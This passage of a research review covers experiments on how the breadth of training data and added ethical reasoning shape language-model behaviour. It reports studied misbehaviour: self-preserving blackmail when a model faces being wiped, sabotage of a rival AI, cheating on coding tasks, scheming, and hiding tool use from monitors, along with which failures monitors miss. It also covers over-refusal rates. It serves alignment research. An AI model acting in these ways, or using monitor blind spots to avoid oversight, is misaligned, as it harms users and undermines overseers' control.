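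One commenter objected that this kind of iteration is largely unnecessary for Anthropic, which tries to give its model a good character. The commenter's analogy was that we don't expect chief executives to become more ethical as they gain experience. The commenter accepted that coverage matters for developers who don't rely on character, and for checking that reinforcement learning doesn't weaken a model's character.

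Hollander replied that the purpose is to find out where the character training worked and where it failed unnoticed. He thinks developers who rely on character need this most, because "be of good character" gives no explicit guidance on, for example, colluding with a competitor over prices. This is a convincing case for mapping the tests. It doesn't really answer the objection as it applies to training, because a developer may not need examples in every bucket if good character carries over to new situations. Experiments would have to show whether filling gaps improves behaviour.

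### Contradictions in the specifications

A behaviour specification can also have gaps or contradict itself. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is a large-scale search for such problems. The researchers came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, the research organisation Constellation and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

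The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations and sampled 150,000 pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a request that forces a trade-off between the two values, along with versions in which the user strongly favours one of them. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The process produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a more varied subset of 300,000.

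Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded. A further step scored each response from 0, if it strongly opposed a value, to 6, if it strongly favoured it. The disagreement on scenario $x$ is

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(r_1^{v}, \dots, r_{12}^{v}\big),$$

where $r_i^{v}$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$ and STD is the standard deviation. If six models strongly favour a value (6) and six are neutral (3), $D$ is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

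That figure alone isn't evidence of a flaw in any specification, because the companies want different things and the scenarios were designed to be divisive. Five OpenAI models provide better evidence, since all are meant to follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models checked their responses against it. A majority of the judges flagged all five responses as non-compliant or unclear in 0.7% of the scenarios where the five models agreed most, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five very different responses all fail, it may be that no response can satisfy the Model Spec.

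Zhang and colleagues found such a conflict between the instruction to assume that users have good intentions and the restrictions on dangerous information. When a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, a model can break the rules whether it helps or refuses. Other parts of the document were too loose. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, and all the responses passed, although only some added useful safety advice.

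Looking only for disagreement between models misses some problems. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers see this as a conflict with the principle that no topic is off limits, although the refusal fits the document's emphasis on factual accuracy.

The judges also interpreted the document differently. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One response followed a parent's request for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude objected to the omission. Such differences matter for methods like SIGMA, which rely on a single model's interpretation of a specification.

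The stress test underrepresents the most hazardous requests because the models that wrote its scenarios often refused to write about biological and chemical dangers. Any developer who generates safety examples with a safety-trained model could have the same problem.

### Sameness in machine-written text

Models also tend to repeat themselves and one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models each write 50 responses to each of a set of open-ended requests. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct way of responding. If the same is true of training scenarios, a developer who adds a second or third model to write them may gain less variety than expected.

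Models' responses may be less alike than they first appeared. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study compared responses to the same request with responses to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a travel plan. With a fairer comparison, much but not all of the sameness disappears. They also found no support for the study's best-known example, the claim that the models' metaphors about time fall into just two clusters.

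Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increases variety, which supports planning categories or decisions before writing the scenarios. Using several models may still help a little, since the three models that wrote scenarios for the stress test differed noticeably in style and in the topics they wrote about most.

### Who judges the responses

Sameness among responses is a particular problem for preference pairs, because people can only choose from what they see. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and all the candidate responses are secular, a religious judge can't show a preference for one that mentions faith. At Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

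Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three of the responses differed by design along a dimension from international research on values, such as traditional versus secular or security versus self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the English responses of 21 language models were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of participants' preferences. When a model produced four responses the usual way, sampling each independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values.

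Asking a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers then tested whether models could learn each kind of preference from the resulting pairs. Models fine-tuned on the usual candidates did little better than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied candidates beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. A model did the judging in this experiment, so the result shows the effect of the candidates but not how well the data represents real people.

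Meta used the same approach to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment. The table compares it with HH-RLHF and with PRISM, a 2024 dataset that was an early attempt to record who the judges were and how they differed.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Judges | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
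| Judges per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

In HH-RLHF, each judge made almost 1,500 comparisons on average, so the habits of a few people could have a large influence. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one judge per prompt, so they cannot be used to measure how often people disagree about the same responses, whereas Community Alignment can for at least some of its prompts.

OpenAI has also surveyed the public, but to check its existing specification, the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may somewhat overstate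 agreement with the Model Spec, because the ranking model had previously trained on human preference data and could agree with people for reasons unrelated to the document. Participants also had to read English and saw only prompts that OpenAI had selected.

The participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good response. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, for 986 prompts, in *CoVal*. Many of them conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for relevant Islamic context.

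In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, scores based on the criteria predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore describe the group better than any one person in it. OpenAI also released a shorter version that keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. It is easier to use for grading, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A model trained on it would get more consistent grades but have less opportunity to learn what the minority wanted.

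## Experiments that vary the breadth of the examples

An audit can find an area that a training set covers poorly, but only an experiment can show whether covering it better changes what the model does. Ideally, the experiment varies the breadth of the examples and holds constant their number, their quality, the starting model and the amount of training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids pits and monsters, and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go to the far right because doing so had always earned them the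 full reward in training.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. These agents ignored the coin much less often, even when the share was only 2%.

Such a small share can be enough because an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right score the same on the other 98% of levels. If coin-seeking scores one point more on the levels where the coin has moved, its average advantage is 0.02. By the selection equation used earlier for reward-seeking, coin-seeking then grows from 1% of attempts to half of them in about 230 units of training time. Moving the coin in 20% of levels would cut that to 23 units. If the coin never moves, coin-seeking has no advantage and doesn't spread.

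The levels already varied before anyone moved the coin, because software generates a new layout for each one, but this didn't help because running to the right works in every layout. The agents needed variety in the coin's position, the one feature that separates the intended rule of getting the coin from the rival rule of running to the right. Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary, but a language model could learn many rival rules that nobody has listed, and it also brings habits from pretraining.

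Researchers who work with language models have varied four aspects of the examples. For the rule against inventing citations, these would be:

- the topic, such as bees or tax law
- the format, such as a chat or a log of tool calls
- the task, such as writing a briefing or checking someone else's references, along with the kind of misbehaviour it invites
- the response, meaning how much the good answers differ from one another when the prompts stay the same

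### Chats, tools and logs

Anthropic partly blamed Claude 4's blackmail on behaviour data that consisted almost entirely of chat, so it tested whether changing the format would help. Kutasov and colleagues took the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, gave it some imitation training, and then ran reinforcement learning on several mixes of environments. The plain environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak attempt from a user, with a short system prompt or none. For the varied environments, the researchers kept the user's messages and added longer, more diverse system prompts and descriptions of unneeded tools. Even these environments were quite unlike the honeypot tests, because the model was always talking to a user.

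Kutasov and colleagues call the resulting speed-up on the honeypots "small but significant" in their results, but write in their introduction that this training "substantially reduced" misbehaviour. The more modest description fits the evidence better, because they show a difference in the speed of improvement.

The experiment changed tools and system prompts together, so we can't tell which of them helped. It also changed more than the format. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request, so the model had to judge an excuse as well as a request.

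Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, varied the format more strictly, though they trained a safety classifier rather than an assistant. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, kept the original prompt and response for each, and had a model rewrite it as a long conversation, a log of an agent using tools, and a log of several agents working together. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier that already worked well on prompts and responses.

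They tested it on agent logs in an unfamiliar layout (ATBench) and on two benchmarks that provide a written policy for judging conduct. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of flagged cases that were unsafe. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
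| Ordinary training on all formats | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus a loss that groups versions of one case | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |

The grouping loss makes the classifier represent different versions of a case in similar ways. For a version $i$ and another version $p$ of the same case, it is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

where $z$ is the classifier's internal summary of a text, scaled to length 1, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over the texts it is comparing with $i$. Suppose there are ten such texts, all with a similarity of 0.2 to $i$, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The loss is 2.30. If training raises the similarity of the matching version to 0.5 and leaves the rest alone, the loss falls to 0.37.

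About 70% of the improvement came from ordinary training on the extra formats, and the rest came from telling the classifier which texts described the same case, so developers who rewrite examples in new formats have reason to keep track of which belong together. However, the table doesn't include a classifier trained on an equal number of extra prompts and responses, so some of the gain may come simply from more training. Pham and colleagues also removed one format at a time and found that the agent logs mattered most. This supports the idea that format matters, but also suggests that the added formats help most when they are close to the ones in the test. Scores on eight standard tests of prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points on average.

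### One topic or twelve

OpenAI has run the largest of these experiments. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wanted to know whether rewarding good conduct in ordinary situations would improve conduct elsewhere. They chose fifteen traits, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Honesty and oversight:** truthfulness, metacognitive transparency (showing assumptions and uncertainty), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), and constraint-honest pragmatism (reaching the goal without quietly breaking rules).
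- **Care about consequences:** downside-aware planning, option-preserving patience, bounded initiative and controlled exploration.
- **Treatment of people:** power-asymmetry awareness, anti-hierarchy governance (open criteria over prestige), universalizable fairness (standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places), human-protective helpfulness and de-escalatory firmness.
- **Usefulness:** situational attunement (reading what the user can actually use right now) and dense usefulness (packing a lot of value into a short answer).

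The twelve domains are art and music, business, creative writing, education, engineering, games, health, law, mathematics, AI research, national security and scientific research. A model received a description of one trait and one domain and wrote a conversation in which behaving well requires more than general helpfulness or a flat refusal. Each conversation has its own rubric.

In one example, important visitors will tour a warehouse in 50 minutes, and the director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter. The brightness is set in the firmware, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. The rubric rewards the AI for preferring the least risky workaround, limiting any update to a few robots on their chargers, setting conditions for aborting it, and plainly stating the remaining risk.

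The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations. A comparison model had the same starting point and the same amount of computing power, but trained on the standard mix alone. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average and the comparison model scored 0.406. The table shows the results on tests that other people built or that OpenAI already used for other purposes.

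| Domains in the 5% | Tests | Better | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 53 outside tests | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 |
| Health only | 19 tests unrelated to health | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues do not say which three tests got significantly worse. Sixteen of the 53 tests use prompts from real use of OpenAI's products, and on these the trait-trained model did better on 14, by an average of 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 works out at about 11.5 points. The benefit in real use may therefore be considerably smaller than the headline figure.

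The health-only version is the most informative about breadth of topic. After training on health conversations alone, the model avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks more often, scoring 0.400 against the comparison model's 0.136. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning was 0.663, against 0.595. It also improved slightly on a general misalignment test, but that gain could easily be chance. In the opposite experiment, the researchers left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved across ten tests of health and mental health.

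A model can therefore learn good conduct in one subject and show it in another. The two averages in the table come from different sets of tests, so they don't show that training on health alone is better than training on twelve domains. The results also don't show how many traits a developer needs, because the comparison model was trained without any trait conversations and the researchers did not compare, say, three traits with fifteen.

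To check whether the conversations were enough by themselves, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the trait-trained model improved on seven. The two training sets would have looked identical in an audit that counted topics and situations.

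Refusals explain part of the improvement. On the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the comparison model 13.2%. In everyday chats, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The researchers also compared scores on prompts that neither model refused, and the trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those tests measure the traits it had practised, and on the other thirteen the average gain was about 0.06. On tests of scheming and of deception in reasoning, it was practically zero. Refusing may be the right response in some of those scenarios, but a gain from refusals doesn't show that the model behaves better when it does the task.

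The trait-trained model also did better on some tasks that have little to do with conduct. It scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 23.4% for the other model. Jagadeesh and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the training does not harm capabilities, but a gain that large could also mean that the two training runs differed in general quality. The error bars reflect variation between test questions but not between repeated training runs, which D'Amour and colleagues found can also differ. The helpfulness control makes a chance difference of this kind less likely, but repeating the runs would be a better test.

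The researchers then tested whether the good behaviour would persist under pressure. They put a persona, such as a careless medical adviser, in front of each conversation and averaged the scores on five tests of health and mental health.

| Persona | Comparison model, without → with persona | Trait-trained model, without → with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gives bad medical guidance | 0.395 → 0.144 | 0.455 → 0.336 |
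| Gives forbidden mental-health responses | 0.395 → 0.184 | 0.455 → 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical guidance | 0.395 → 0.483 | 0.455 → 0.548 |

The trait-trained model resisted the harmful personas much better and followed the helpful one about equally well, so it hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions.

In a second test of persistence, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's health scores fell by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.33 for a model without trait training. The difference was much larger on three tests unrelated to health, where the trait-trained model's scores fell by 0.10 and the other model's by 0.36. However, the other model had not gone through any reinforcement learning. As the researchers acknowledge, its weaker resistance might be due as easily to the lack of standard training, which made up 95% of the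 reinforcement learning, as to the lack of trait conversations, which made up 5%.

### New tasks and new kinds of failure

Good behaviour doesn't always carry over this easily, even between tasks that look alike. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to create and update records in customer-management software, for example by adding an account with a given name and phone number. The safety rules required the model to tell the user before saving personal data, warn the user if a new contact had neither a phone number nor an email address, and flag suspicious values, such as a phone number without ten digits.

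GPT-5.2 demonstrated the tasks both with and without the rules in its prompt. Separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B then learned to imitate the safe and the unsafe demonstrations on 24 tasks, without seeing the rules. The researchers tested the copies on new runs of those tasks and on six tasks kept out of training. They also ran a similar experiment with a small neural network that steers a simulated drone. The table gives the percentage of wrong actions for the software and a scaled squared error for the drone, so only rows for the same setting are comparable.

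| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer software | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer software | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Drone | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Drone | Withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Drone | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 24.8 |

The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on familiar software tasks. On new ones, the error rose by 9.5 points for the safe teacher and 1.2 points for the unsafe one.

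Slutzky and colleagues suggest that the right action changes more sharply from task to task once safety matters. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{V_1 \neq V_2} \frac{\lVert f(V_1) - f(V_2)\rVert}{\lVert V_1 - V_2\rVert},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are descriptions of two tasks and $f$ gives the best way to do each. The constant is the largest change in behaviour per unit of change in the task. Adding a phone field to a form, for instance, means just one more entry for a careless agent, but a safe agent also has to check the digits and warn the user before saving. For a simple class of control problems, the researchers prove that under certain conditions the constant can be arbitrarily many times larger with safety requirements than without them. Functions with a large constant are generally harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

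They conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough and that safety may need a fundamentally different approach. The experiment with the language model supports a narrower conclusion, because it compares two teachers at a fixed breadth of 24 tasks and so doesn't show whether 240 tasks would close the gap. An action also counts as wrong unless its text matches the teacher's exactly, even if it is an appropriate warning in slightly different words. The safe teacher took about 14% more actions than the unsafe one because it followed the rules, and errors on those extra actions alone could account for much of the gap.

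The type of rule may also help explain why these results differ from OpenAI's. A large model probably has some idea of what honesty means in any subject before its behaviour training starts. But it would not have learned from pretraining that the company in the customer-software experiment wants a warning whenever a deal exceeds $5,000, which is one of the rules tested. The models also differed enormously in size, and one learned by imitation while the other learned from graded rewards.

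Another experiment varied the kinds of misbehaviour in the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, studied monitors, which read a conversation and flag misbehaviour by the assistant. Existing monitors have been trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a kind of failure it doesn't include. So the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations and left out seven kinds of failure.

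Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind. At that setting, a monitor built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, caught 91% of familiar failures but an average of only 31% across the seven new kinds. It caught 83% of responses in which the assistant tries to control the user, 37% of scheming, 3% of cases where the assistant hides its use of tools, and none of the insecure code.

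To test whether more diverse data would help, Feng and colleagues first added one of the seven kinds at a time to the training set. This sometimes improved detection of another kind, but often because the two were similar. For example, training on one form of deception about tools improved detection of the other.

They then separated this effect from any benefit of diversity itself. For each kind of failure, they counted the cases caught by at least one of six monitors, each trained on a different one of the remaining kinds. They compared that total with the number caught by a single monitor trained on all six kinds together. If one specialised monitor catches 40 cases in 100 and another catches 20 different ones, the combined monitor has to catch more than 60 to show that learning from several kinds at once helps.

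The combined monitor did much better on hidden tool use and on scheming, but about as well as the separate monitors on most of the other kinds. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diversity alone. Their comparison may understate the value of diversity, because each of the six separate monitors can raise false alarms on 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the combined monitor was limited to 1%. But the combined monitor had the advantage of training on more examples than any of the others.

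A narrower gap was much easier to close. Feng and colleagues also built a detector that flags conversations unlike its training data. Together, the detector and the monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, which was missing from the training set. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many real failures as before. As in CoinRun, a few examples made a large difference because the researchers knew exactly which feature was missing.

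### Many ways to refuse

A developer can also keep the prompts and vary only the responses. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, did this with refusals of harmful requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on the same prompts with four sets of responses, from the least to the most varied:

1. the single sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"
2. ten similar sentences, assigned at random
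3. full safe responses from another model, Qwen3-8B
4. those full responses rewritten in ten styles, such as playful, poetic and technical

The more varied the responses, the higher the share of safe answers after training. The researchers then tried to undo the training with either harmful responses or ordinary instruction data unrelated to safety. In both cases, models with more varied refusals lost their safety more slowly, even when the comparison started from the same level of safety.

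Huang and colleagues had predicted this from a formula for how training changes the probability of a safe response. One part of the formula describes a tendency to spring back to earlier behaviour. In the simplest case, where training on one token doesn't affect similar ones, it is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^{+})^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_j (\tilde\pi_j^{-})^2.$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ is the probability that the response will be safe, and $\pi^{-}$ is the probability that it will not. $\tilde\pi_i^{+}$ are the probabilities of each possible next token in the safe responses, and $\tilde\pi_j^{-}$ are those in the unsafe responses. A negative value moves the model away from safety. The sums are large when the model nearly always picks the same token.

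Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time and spreads its unsafe responses evenly over ten possible tokens. If all its safe responses continue with the same token, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they are spread evenly over ten tokens, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, so the model is under far less pressure to revert when its safe responses are varied. The researchers couldn't measure these forces in a real language model, so they treat their experiments as consistent with the formula, not as a direct test of it.

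The four sets differ in content as well as style, because the full responses in the last two are longer than the stock refusals in the first two and may explain the problem or offer an alternative. Going from one refusal sentence to ten, or from plain responses to restyled ones, comes closer to changing style alone. The researchers also measured safety on the same collection of prompts that they used for training. The results therefore show that varied responses made the training more effective and more durable, but not that the models refused new kinds of harmful request.

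### Quantity, quality and the choice of tests

Of the four kinds of breadth, topic variety seems to matter least for general traits such as honesty, judging by OpenAI's health-only model. Format variety appears to matter when a system moves from chats to tools or agent logs. Behaviour transfers least reliably to new tasks and new kinds of failure, especially when the rule is specific to one workplace or the new failure looks nothing like the old ones. Varied responses appear to help a model retain what it has already learned.

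This ranking is tentative because each experiment changed something besides breadth, most often the number of examples. The combined monitor and the classifier trained on several formats both had more examples than the systems they were compared with. OpenAI controlled this better by fixing the share of new data at 5%, and Huang and colleagues did so by reusing the same prompts.

Quality is harder to hold constant. OpenAI's trait conversations came with rubrics written for each situation, so they may simply have given the model clearer feedback than the standard data they replaced. The longer refusals came from a capable model, while the stock sentences contained almost no information. Anthropic's ablation of its difficult advice set had already shown how much the quality of responses can matter when the prompts stay the same. (Experiments on reasons and documents, in the next section, deal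 with this more directly.)

The choice of tests can also affect the result. Tool descriptions are more likely to look useful in a test that involves tools, and agent logs in a test made up of agent logs. Alignment tests correlate only weakly with one another across models, so a different set of 53 tests might have given OpenAI a noticeably different count.

A cleaner experiment would use one pipeline to write eight training sets of 2,000 examples each, covering every combination of one or twelve topics, one or five formats, and three or fifteen traits. Training three copies of the model on each set, with different random seeds, would take 24 runs. The tests would use topics, formats and traits that appear in none of the sets. The narrowest set would have about 667 examples for each combination of topic, format and trait, and the broadest only about two, so the experiment could also show at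 what point extra breadth leaves too few examples of each kind to learn from.

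## Experiments that add reasons and principles

When a user asks for a study on rooftop beehives, an honest answer can simply admit that the model can't name one it is sure exists, or it can add that the user might pass an invented reference on to someone who relies on it. The shorter answer fits the rule "never cite studies about bees" as well as it fits the intended rule, but the longer one fits the bee rule much less well, because its reason applies equally to a court filing. If models learn from such reasons, a developer could cover more situations with the same number of examples by including a reason in each one.

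### The same restraint, with and without an explanation

Kutasov and colleagues turned to this idea after a more obvious remedy gave disappointing results. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to their honeypot tests. In each one, the assistant has a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't use the unethical method, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. Its average misalignment rate across three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary post-training worked even worse, probably because that model was itself bad at evaluating such situations.

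The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt Claude used when writing the responses, for example to be open about uncertainty, to oppose deception, or to argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. They removed these instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 saw only the scenario and the response. The best set, which combined several instructions, reduced the rate to about 3%.

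Two published transcripts show the difference. In one, from the set without extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged boats is about to be compared with a rival, and staff suggest sabotaging the rival. The AI's response mostly discusses the situation and its goals, and rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences at the end. In the other, from the set with extra instructions, an AI could falsify performance data. It lists its obligations, points out that the comparison it faces is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels.

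| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, assistant resists | About 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, assistant resists and reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger version of the set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

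The number of transcripts doesn't explain the drop from 15% to 3%, because the researchers repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results. But the instructions changed more than the amount of explanation. They also asked for transparency and deference, and the AI that objects through proper channels does something the boat-repair AI never does. Sonnet 4 may have learned from that extra conduct as much as from the reasons. Reasons alone also don't account for another result. Kutasov and colleagues report a stronger effect when a system prompt telling the model to stop at nothing came before well-behaved responses during training, and that prompt contains no ethical reasoning. A cleaner experiment would compare training on one set of responses with training on a copy that has the explanations removed.

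The difficult advice set, in the last row of the table, matched the result of the 85-million-token set with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It did so even though its examples, in which Claude only gives advice, look much less like the tests. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment, ahead of the models trained on either size of the honeypot-like set.

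Advice is a good format for teaching reasons because the whole response is spent weighing the options, whereas an assistant can refuse a bribe in one line. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice set works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The comparison can't confirm this, since the two sets also differ in subject, format and the way Claude wrote and rewrote the responses. Without the final rewriting step, the advice set barely worked either (19%). The 28-fold saving can therefore be attributed only to the whole method, not to the ethical reasoning alone.

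The explanations seem to carry over into the model's own decisions. In the scenario where Kyle is about to wipe the model, Sonnet 4 used to argue that its goal justified blackmail. In a published transcript from after the advice training, the model considers five options, including blackmail and telling the leadership about the affair, and decides to comply because the company's leaders had approved the wipe. This is only one transcript, and the developers chose it.

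### Teaching the principles as documents

If explanations help, a developer could also teach them before the model has learned to be an assistant. Anthropic does this with its behaviour specification, *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and conduct it intends for Claude. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. In *synthetic document training*, Claude writes articles, podcast transcripts, stories and other texts that discuss the constitution or depict AIs that follow it. A base model then learns to predict every token of these texts, as in pretraining, without user or assistant turns. Afterwards it trains on a small, general set of chats so that it can hold a conversation.

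Anthropic's prompts ask for documents in a range of tones, including some that criticise the constitution, and forbid invented facts about the outside world. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of document. The most effective either imitated ordinary internet text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, like a student's report on a country's constitution. The researchers think these documents let the model explore the ideas instead of treating them as orders.

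Training on a large mix of constitution documents and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested. The constitution doesn't directly mention the blackmail scenarios, so the improvement must come from generalisation.

Unlike transcripts of good conduct, the stories can narrate what a character thinks and feels while deciding. About 12,000 of them (30 million tokens) show an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, often in low-stakes exchanges with an awkward user. Adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in honeypot tests by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues believe the psychological content matters, but they concede that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.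 They didn't compare the stories with versions that lacked the inner monologue.

The 19% rate after hundreds of millions of tokens of documents isn't comparable with the 1% rate after 3 million tokens of advice. The document experiments started from a base model with little other training, and the 19% is for blackmail alone, while the advice set improved a finished model that started with a rate of 22% averaged over three honeypots. The documents are also supposed to convey the whole constitution, whereas the advice set was built around one kind of failure.

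#### Why documents might work better than chat

For each set of documents, Kutasov and colleagues trained separate models on the documents and on chats with the same content. To make each chat, they had Claude write a user question that a document, lightly rephrased, would answer. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer details about it, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

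Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents during pretraining, while it mostly learns from chats how an assistant behaves. If the assistant in a chat describes a constitution that the model has never heard of, the model may learn either that the constitution exists or that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values. A document doesn't have the second problem. This is plausible, but the comparison used questions about the constitution, so it shows only that documents are better for teaching *knowledge* of the principles, not that they are better for teaching a model to act on them.

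A model could also memorise the constitution and recite it without following it. To check for this, the researchers compared models trained on different document mixes. Those that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. That is encouraging, but the larger document sets contained both more facts and more descriptions of well-behaved AIs, so recall and behaviour could improve together without one causing the other.

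#### Whether the gain survives reinforcement learning

Most of a model's reinforcement learning comes after it trains on the documents, and could erase their effect. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One trained only on general chat and tool-use examples. The other three trained first on constitution documents, and then one trained on the same general examples, one on demonstrations of harmless conduct, and one on good answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. The advantage from the documents and the better demonstrations persisted, and the researchers conclude that the methods reinforce each other.

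This was an easy test, because the rewards encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. OpenAI ran a harder one in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, using documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). That paper had found that extra text about well-behaved AIs improves alignment and that the improvement persists through imitation and preference training. Most of the benefit appeared even if the text was added only in the last 10% of the base model's training. OpenAI compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, the second on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

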